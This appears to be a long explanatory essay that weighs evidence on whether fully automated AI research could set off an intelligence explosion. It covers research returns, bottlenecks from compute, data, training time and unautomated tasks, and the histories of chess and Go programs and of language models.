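Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's figures to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. After about eight and a half doublings, the growth rate is ten times higher than at the start. Chan and colleagues assumed that the first doubling would take four and a half months, as doublings do now, and calculated that nine doublings would take about 17 months. If r stayed at its present level and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within a year and a half.

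The date is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the difference between a and b as well as on their ratio. An a of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with a's purpose of allowing for duplicated work. If a and b were both half as large, r would be the same, but the growth rate would take about 32 months to rise tenfold.

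Software is also only one source of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates AI progress after full automation with compute held constant. They assume that half of recent progress came from better software and half from more compute. On that assumption, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now to keep overall progress at its present pace, and ten times as fast to make overall progress five times faster. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about ten weeks, instead of the five that Chan and colleagues give.

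Some of their other assumptions may be too cautious. They start from today's pace, but a sudden increase in the number of researchers could make even the first doubling much shorter. Chan and colleagues also note that many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, smarter AI would add more to research than they calculated. Either way, the year and a half starts at full automation, and the equation doesn't show when that will happen.

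### The effect of fixed compute

All these estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. If part of the software progress was due to bigger experiments, r would be lower in a software-driven explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed. Eth and Davidson cut their best guess from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 for this reason.

Ho and Whitfill tried to include compute directly, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute took about two thirds of the research budget, so they gave it a weight of two thirds in research effort. These figures give an r of about 0.96, which is a little under the threshold and half the value they got for language models by counting papers.

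Holding compute fixed makes a bigger difference. If compute for experiments accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, AI workers can multiply only the remaining third, so a third of r must exceed 1. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates would then fall below the threshold, with the range of 1.2 to 1.9 shrinking to 0.4 to 0.6.

So the same estimates can support an explosion or rule it out, depending on whether abundant AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Ho and Whitfill based the two-thirds weight on spending in a period when compute and researchers were both growing. It may not hold when researchers are almost free, because they could design better experiments or find methods that need fewer. The shortage could also be worse than the weight implies if some experiments have no substitute. The history of r cannot settle this, so Ho and Whitfill want trials that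 randomly assign researchers compute budgets of different sizes.

### How strong the loop is now

Multiplying r by a third is a special case of a general test. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if r × s is greater than 1. In the standard model, s is 1 because research is fully automated and compute for experiments is left out. Ho and Whitfill's correction lowers s to one third. While people still do much of the research, s could be lower still.

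*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this form to estimate how strong the loop is today. Its first estimate of r is about 1, because software efficiency had been tripling every year, and the number of researchers and the supply of chips had each been growing at roughly the same rate.

To estimate the other half of the test, Cunningham and colleagues measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Historically, doubling training compute has added about four and a half points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With r at 1, the loop would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research about 15% more productive.

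They compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI was giving engineers little clear benefit. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. That makes r × s a little under 0.6, so the loop would need to strengthen by a factor of less than two to reach the threshold.

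Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Another sign of this is that a loop with people still in it comes out stronger than a fully automated loop would be under Ho and Whitfill's correction. The alternative is that smarter AI helps research much more than extra copies do, so a model that counts copies misses most of the benefit.

The average could also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The value of r is just as uncertain. One estimate they list has software efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would raise r from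 1 to about 2.1 and take the loop past the threshold.

In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, two of the authors call their calibration "very loose", which seems right. The result is a reason to doubt that the loop was already sustaining itself, but it is little help in predicting when it might start to.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In a 2026 guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, with r at 1, this would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Naam relies heavily on evidence from inside OpenAI that AI systems still need human help with many short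 research tasks.

He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, and thinks progress will be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, though he doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. But the equations also allow s to rise gradually through many ordinary improvements as AI takes over more of the research, until r × s passes 1 without any single advance that looks like a breakthrough.

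Chan and colleagues disagree with Naam about what would follow full automation. They think the preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible, whereas he sees no sign in today's data that even a fully autonomous loop would produce one. In the equations, they disagree about how large r and s would be once people had left the loop. r × s will pass 1 if r is above 1 and AI labour can replace the other inputs research now needs. If AI labour can't replace them, s will stay low however many AI researchers there are.

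## What could hold the feedback loop back: computing power, data, time and unautomated tasks

Even if AI does most AI research, the research will still need chips for experiments, data for training and time for training runs to finish. For a while it will also need people, because some tasks are harder to automate than others. A shortage of any of these could keep r × s below 1.

### Computing power for experiments

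With compute for experiments held fixed, Ho and Whitfill's figures could support an explosion or rule it out, depending on how well extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and enough researchers can compensate for the shortage. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage of chips eventually limits progress. At 0, adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing.

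Suppose chips and researchers count equally, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the chips stay the same. In the equation economists usually use, total research effort rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and only about twofold if it is 0.5. At 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double total research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a fully automated loop. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop explodes whenever r is above 1, as in the standard model. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can't keep accelerating unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider that condition implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

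The ceiling might still be high enough for a large jump in speed. With an elasticity of 0.5, speed could rise almost tenfold if chips counted for a tenth of research effort, instead of half as in the example above. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI making a similar point. How long the acceleration could last depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate.

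Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, using spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other. Across 27 yearly observations, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.58% in computing per employee. That estimated elasticity implies that chips and researchers are good substitutes.

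They then assumed that research needs experiments close in scale to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each calculation got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for inputs that, like left and right shoes, are useful only together.

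Whether computing power holds the feedback loop back depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, better software doesn't relax the limit, because it lets the same chips train larger models and the experiments have to grow to match. Learning to work with smaller experiments would help only once. A company that could trust experiments a thousandth the size of its largest models could run a thousand times as many as at full size with the same chips, but that number would then be fixed too. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues consider this plausible, since researchers can already predict some results from very small models, but they warn that small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scales.

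Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is strong evidence. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that the assumption could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, cites research showing that most R&D computing goes to producing data and to internal research, with less going to final training runs. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. That puts it on the other side of the threshold, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively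 similar.

### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project instantly, and people take as long as before to do the other 10%. The project then takes a tenth of the original time, so AI can make it at most ten times faster. If AI did its 90% only ten times faster than people, the project would take 19% of the original time, making it about five times faster. If AI could do 99% of the work, the maximum speed-up would be a hundredfold. Once AI is fast, further acceleration depends mostly on how quickly the share of work left to people shrinks.

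In the standard growth model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a growth model that separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work on those tasks AI can do with a given amount of compute.

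An intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can already do, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to finish. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

The tasks left to humans limit research less in this model than in the simple arithmetic, because extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. At Tadepalli's central value for this effect, automating 90% of tasks could raise research capacity to as much as 370 times that of the human staff alone, if AI labour were unlimited. If no task could make up for any other, the maximum would again be ten times. The central value comes from a model of automation across the whole economy, so nobody yet knows which figure is more accurate for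 AI research.

To see whether recent progress has been fast enough, Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each kind of progress. Efficiency returns are 1.07, just above the threshold. That figure relies mainly on how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Capability returns are much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that an AI system succeeds at 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. If research work divides into short and long tasks as he assumes, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

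Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying the inputs across plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, though he says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The result that unautomated tasks are the smaller obstacle is surprising, and it depends on assuming that only length makes a task hard. In the model, AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But choosing a research direction might take an expert only an afternoon and still be among the last things AI learns to do well. If so, the model's capability returns are too high. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could make an explosion harder. And it treats AI that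 chooses directions better than any person only as more efficient, which could understate what such an AI would contribute.

Limited chips and unautomated tasks look like less fixed constraints in a model of the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere led to a mathematical singularity within six years.

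Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. Unautomated tasks therefore might not stop an explosion, but they assume in their simulation that software research is fully automated. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

### Training data

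Pretraining needs huge amounts of human writing. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also find it hard to write useful examples for systems more capable than themselves.

Models can produce much of their own training data when a computer can check the answers. A model can write and attempt many mathematics problems, and a program can keep only the correct solutions. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. The same approach suits code and parts of AI research. But checking whether a change to a training method helped often means training another model, so overcoming a shortage of data in AI research can require more chips.

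Other parts of research are harder to turn into training material. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of what an AI researcher needs to know is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet. This includes knowing how to judge which experiments are worth running and how to coordinate dozens of projects at once. He imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he thought, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to use them would fail.

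Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies, has already run into a version of this problem. It needs experts in attacking AI systems to design tasks that train models to resist attacks, and it can hire only a limited number of good ones. Peter McIntyre, who runs the company, warns that developers who try to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".

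Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic. He notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data Waymo needed for its driverless cars, and concludes that much more efficient learning must be possible. He expects automated researchers to achieve it fairly quickly, and he thinks a system that learned efficiently in many digital fields would need little human data to move into physical ones. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since the teenager has spent many years learning to see and move around. It still shows that today's learning methods are far from the best possible, but it doesn't show how long finding better ones would take.

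Cunningham and colleagues mention some evidence for Davidson's view, from an analysis that found most algorithmic progress has helped developers get more out of the data they have. Reed doubts that even very good automated researchers would be as strong at inventing new paradigms. If getting past the data limit requires Davidson's new learning method, the distance is better measured in breakthroughs than in years, because the limit could last a long time or one discovery could remove most of it.

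The limit may also affect AI research less than fields such as biology, where an AI system may have to wait for cells to grow before it learns whether an idea was right. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag behind.

### Training runs and work that can't happen all at once

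If every new generation of AI needed a three-month training run, there could be only four generations a year, no matter how many researchers were working on them. For AI to progress at ten times today's pace, each generation would have to bring as much progress as AI now makes in two and a half years.

Besides improving existing models, developers can use better methods to shorten training runs. With a method ten times as efficient, a company could train an equally capable model in about nine days instead of three months. But it would give up the more capable model it could have trained by using the better method for the full three months.

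AI has begun to shorten training runs. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, reduced the training time of language models by 1%. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson thought long training runs would slow progress but might not prevent an intelligence explosion. There is no direct evidence of how much the workarounds could help.

Research also involves many smaller waits that adding workers doesn't remove. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. A good simulator might let them test many ideas at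 once. Trammell calls anything that helps people or AI systems divide up research and recombine the results "parallelization technology".

The standard growth equation sets no limit on parallel work. In Trammell's model, either the supply of researchers or the technology for using them sets the limit, depending on which is scarcer. If that technology improves at least as quickly as research effort grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion is delayed. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

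We can't tell from past values of r which of these will happen. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than ways to use them, so a limit on parallel work could have existed all along without showing up in the data. An r below 1 would still be evidence against an explosion, but an r above 1 is weaker evidence for one than the standard model suggests.

AI systems that do research should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But he too worries about copies having the same blind spots, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. He thinks developers should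 eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he argues that forecasts of its timing leave out a quantity that researchers have barely studied. To measure it, he suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. The experiment would show at what group size extra agents start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools could raise that number.

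### Many small losses

The limits could also hold the loop back together, even if none is severe enough to stop it alone. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argues for something like this in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expected very rapid progress that year. But he thinks some of the benefit is lost at each stage, so in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

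Lambert thinks much of the loss comes from the difference between improving one number and building a good model. AI agents can already lower a model's test error by themselves, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. He says over 90% of the difficulty of training a model well after pretraining lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. He remembers similar excitement during his PhD, between 2017 and 2022, about automated machine learning, which never changed his job.

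He also doubts that people can direct a huge AI workforce. A researcher benefits greatly from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. And because the largest experiments are so expensive, people will keep arguing over who gets the chips.

Losses like these multiply together. If three of them each removed 30% of the benefit, about a third would be left. A loop with an r × s of 2 before the losses would then fall to about 0.7 and fade, while one that started at 3 would end just above 1 and could still accelerate. Lambert's frictions are therefore a good reason to distrust calculations that leave them out, but they don't show that self-improvement must fall short of an explosion. Whether it does depends on how strong the loop would be without them and whether the losses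 stay as large as they are now.

At least one of these constraints, unautomated tasks, may be shrinking. When Lambert wrote, Anthropic's AI systems were completing about 1% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision. By August 2026, the share had risen to 26%, according to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues.

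## The record of game-playing programs

Board games give a long record of AI progress to compare with what people expected at the time. Programmers have written programs to play them since the early 1950s, every game has a clear result, and several experts predicted roughly when a machine would beat the best human players. Some of their predictions were too early and others too late.

### Chess

In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, then won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. It relied mostly on search, examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with formulas that people had written.

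Simon was far too optimistic, but chess programs did improve steadily. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a sudden jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* applies this measure to the best program's rating each year from 1984 to 2018, using a Swedish association's list. No jump reached ten years. The most notable, in 2008, equaled four years, and part of it came from faster computers that the association introduced at about the same time as a strong new program. Deep Blue ran on special-purpose chips and isn't on the list, so we can't tell from these ratings whether it was a jump.

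Chess programs also took a long time to surpass people. Katja Grace estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that they took about 49 years to go from human beginner to superhuman play.

### Forecasts about Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Judging who is ahead in an unfinished game is even harder, because counting the pieces gives a rough idea in chess but nothing so simple works in Go. Good, who wrote about the game for New Scientist in 1965, thought a programmer would have to either formalise principles of strategy more mysterious than those of chess or write a program that could learn.

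In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win, The New York Times quoted Piet Hut as saying it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. This is a weak example of an expert getting AI wrong, because Hut was an astrophysicist and said only what might happen. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He thought a program would have to play intelligently, as a person does.

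Some chess people disagreed. The ChessBase article *Forget chess* predicted that number-crunching would probably succeed first, as it had in chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, also backed brute force, and in 2007 he expected it to produce a champion-level machine within ten years. He was right about the timing, but the winning program needed much more than brute force.

Go programs had started to improve quickly the year before, thanks to a method called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays many fast, partly random games from there to the end and counts how often each side wins. It then spends more time on the moves that do well. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) suggested that programs using randomness in this way might finally master the game.

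The weaker player in Go can start with extra stones on the board, and the size of this handicap shows how far programs had come by then. In 2008 a program given nine stones beat a professional, and by 2012 the best program needed only four. In 2014 Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone, one of the leading programs, still needed four. A journalist asked Coulom that year when a machine would win without a handicap, and he said "maybe ten years" but added that he didn't like making predictions.

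In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wasn't sure what to make of the result when DeepMind announced it in January 2016, because the best players were in Asia. Two months later AlphaGo beat one of them, Lee Sedol of South Korea, 4–1.

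DeepMind and others said at the time that experts had expected this to take another decade or more. On the eve of the Lee match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that nobody had properly surveyed the experts and that they didn't all agree. A year earlier, Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, had told him that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the ratings of Go programs and predicted that they would reach that level in 2015, about a year too early.

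A simple trend line gave the best forecast of the date. By 2014, however, the trend seemed to have stalled, and it resumed only with new methods. Someone who trusted the line would have predicted the right year without knowing which methods would be needed. Coulom understood the existing methods as well as anyone, but his forecast was wrong by about eight years.

### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a tree search. The first, the policy network, assigned a probability to each possible move in a position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo*, 2016). A language model learns to predict the next word in a similar way.

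The policy network then played against earlier versions of itself. Reinforcement learning made the moves from its wins more likely and the moves from its losses less likely. This trained the network to win rather than just to play like the people in the database.

The second network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on millions of positions from self-play games, each labelled with the eventual winner. It gave the program a way to judge unfinished games, which nobody had managed to write down as rules.

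During a real game, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It followed moves that the policy network rated highly or that had already turned out well, while leaving some room for moves it had barely examined. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played from there to the end, and used that score to update its evaluation of every move along the way. After repeating this many thousands of times, it played the move it had explored most. The policy network narrowed the moves it had to consider, and with the value network it could evaluate a position without searching to the end of the game.

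DeepMind then removed most of the human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, learned from no human games and began by playing at random. DeepMind gave it the rules and the positions of the stones, but not the hand-designed features that the original AlphaGo had used. A single network both suggested moves and evaluated positions, and the program no longer played fast games to the end to help judge a position.

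AlphaGo Zero's training was a feedback loop. The program chose better moves with search than its network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger. After three days of training, the program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against the AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017.

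AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same design. It even dropped AlphaGo Zero's shortcut of treating rotated Go positions as essentially the same. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits it as the first program to be both general and strong, after decades in which the best chess and shogi programs relied on methods specific to each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero defeated Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

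### New ideas or more computing power

Most of AlphaGo's techniques already existed. Tree search had been standard in Go programs for years, and researchers at Facebook and the maker of a program called Zen had begun to combine it with neural networks before DeepMind announced its win. Facebook's program had climbed two or three amateur ranks in a few months. The new parts were mainly the value network and the way AlphaGo combined the value and policy networks with the search.

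Brundage argued that people should give AlphaGo's win less weight because of the resources behind it. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's program had one or two. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than had been reported for any earlier Go program. Brundage noted that with 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than its best rivals.

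DeepMind's tests on different hardware, at two seconds a move, suggest that he discounted it too much. AlphaGo's rating was about 2,180 with one graphics chip, 2,890 with eight and 3,168 with 280, so most of the gain came from the first few extra chips. Facebook's largest version already used 64. The single-machine AlphaGo also won all but one of roughly 500 games against other programs. Nobody ran the rival programs on matching hardware, so we can't divide the lead precisely between hardware and software, but better software must explain a good part of it.

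The later versions needed less hardware to play but a great deal to train. AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, whereas the version that beat Lee had used 48. DeepMind used 5,000 such chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games. The new methods did without human games largely by using computing power instead.

### Was AlphaGo a jump above the trend?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports 21 case studies of technologies that seemed likely to have made sudden jumps. They include chess and image recognition but not Go. Of the 38 trends examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more. That share is probably well above the one for technology in general, because the group went looking for jumps. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the deep-learning boom, was not a jump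 of that size in image recognition.

Handicaps allow a rough version of the same test for Go. Between 2008 and 2014, the head start that the best programs needed against professionals fell from nine stones to four, about 0.8 stones a year. By January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo had won 60 online games in a row against professionals, and DeepMind rated it three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. Programs had therefore gained at least seven stones in a little under three years, which would have taken more than eight years at the old rate. This put AlphaGo between five and six years ahead of the trend.

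That is a large jump by the standards of chess, though it falls short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts counts as substantial. Its size depends on the starting point. Go programs improved much more slowly before 2006, so a trend line through the whole history would make the jump look bigger, as would one starting in 2012, when progress seemed to stall. Adjusting for DeepMind's extra hardware and staff would make it smaller. The calculation also mixes professionals of different strengths, and DeepMind measured the last three stones by playing its own programs against each other, which may exaggerate the difference.

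Measured by when a program first beat the best players, AlphaGo was hardly a jump, since Yamashita's trend line had pointed to 2015. How far it surpassed them afterwards was more surprising. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman. They went from needing four stones against a professional to beating Ke Jie in about the last three years of that period.

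A series of posts from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, made the same point as Thorstad about the linear rise of chess ratings, and some readers replied that AlphaZero overturned it. But AlphaZero's chess rating seems to have been just under 3,500 in 2017, according to Grace, and the top program on the Swedish list had reached 3,529 by 2019. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but AlphaZero doesn't look far above the trend.

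The notable result was that one method mastered three games. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises the possibility that few people had tried to do that before, which would make a sudden gain less surprising, but AI Impacts had not investigated this. It also considered a single jump only weak evidence that others were coming, which seems fair.

### From Go to general AI

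Go offers considerable support to people who expect rapid progress. Strong players found the game so hard to explain that they spoke of intuition, and a program learned something that served the same purpose. Its method carried over to other games and, in AlphaGo Zero, used no human examples. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi told the Future of Life Institute in January 2016 that AlphaGo's techniques seemed general enough to be useful beyond games. After AlphaGo, the need for intuition was a poor reason to expect that automating a task would take decades.

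Go also offers no support for the idea that progress must slow near the human level. Brundage noticed that more hardware alone could take the same program from amateur to professional strength. He saw a similar pattern in Atari games, where AI systems were close to human performance only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before going well past it.

But Go is unusually well suited to machine learning. Its rules never change, so a program can work out what position will follow any move. Simulating a game takes almost no computation, and the final score shows who won. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in its first three days. A manager can't try a decision five million times, and may wait years to find out whether it was a good one.

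These advantages don't all matter equally. DeepMind's later program MuZero matched AlphaZero without being given the rules, by learning to predict whatever it needed for planning. So a learner doesn't need a perfect simulator built in advance. MuZero still needed huge numbers of games with clear results, and nobody has shown that self-play works without them. Reinforcement learning on language models likewise works best with results that a computer can check.

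A general method can produce narrow systems. AlphaZero used the same method for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and the chess network couldn't play Go. Brundage thought that AI had so far shown general ways to build narrow systems, and that progress on those need not bring much progress towards a single system with many abilities.

AlphaGo Zero's training loop looks like a small intelligence explosion, since each improvement helped produce the next and the program went from random moves to superhuman play in days. But it improved very quickly at first and then more slowly, and it improved only its play. People had designed the learning method, and the program could not change it. Walsh drew this distinction between doing a task well and getting better at learning.

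An AI system that does AI research could change the learning method, but only parts of that work give feedback as quick and clear as a game of Go does.

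## The record of language models

A program can learn Go from who wins each game, but a piece of writing has no winner. Language models first learned by predicting the next word in text that people had written, and for years they were poor at anything that needed several correct steps in a row. Researchers later also trained them by trial and reward on problems with checkable answers, and in about two years the models went from school competitions to famous open problems in mathematics.

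### From the transformer to GPT-4

Before 2017, most language programs read one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. Training was slow because the program couldn't start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth, and details from early words tended to be lost. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a design that avoided both problems. A transformer lets each word draw information directly from other words in the passage, giving each a weight that depends on what the network learned in training. In "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped", for example, it can learn to give "Maria" a high weight when it processes "she".

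Translation programs had already used this technique, called attention, as an addition to the older design. The 2017 paper kept attention and dropped the rest of that design. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. The researchers wanted better translation, but their design also made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

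OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion adjustable settings and could write a few coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without further training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the best score rose from 44% in 2021 to GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023, not far below the estimated expert level of 89.8%.

Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that pretraining loss falls regularly as compute increases, by about 11% for every tenfold increase. Companies could therefore predict a larger model's loss before paying to train it, but not what the model could do. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right and smaller versions did much worse.

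Gradual improvement can look like a sudden new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 200 attempts. At 98% per step it will succeed 36% of the time, and at 99.5%, 78% of the time. Someone who looked only at finished solutions would see a long period of failure followed by a rapid rise in the success rate.

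### Step-by-step reasoning and trial and reward

A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces, so a model that has to answer immediately can't work out much. In 2022 Google researchers showed that large models did far better when the examples in the prompt included the reasoning steps as well as the answer. A model that writes out its steps gets more computation and can use earlier steps in later ones. With this change to the prompt, Google's PaLM model went from solving 18% of a set of grade-school word problems to 57%.

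OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answered. OpenAI gave few details of the training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in January 2025. DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero to reason without using human examples of reasoning. It compared each attempt's score with the average for the same problem, so if four attempts out of sixteen were right, training favoured whatever had led to those four. The model began to write longer solutions, check its work and abandon approaches that weren't working. Its score on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71%.

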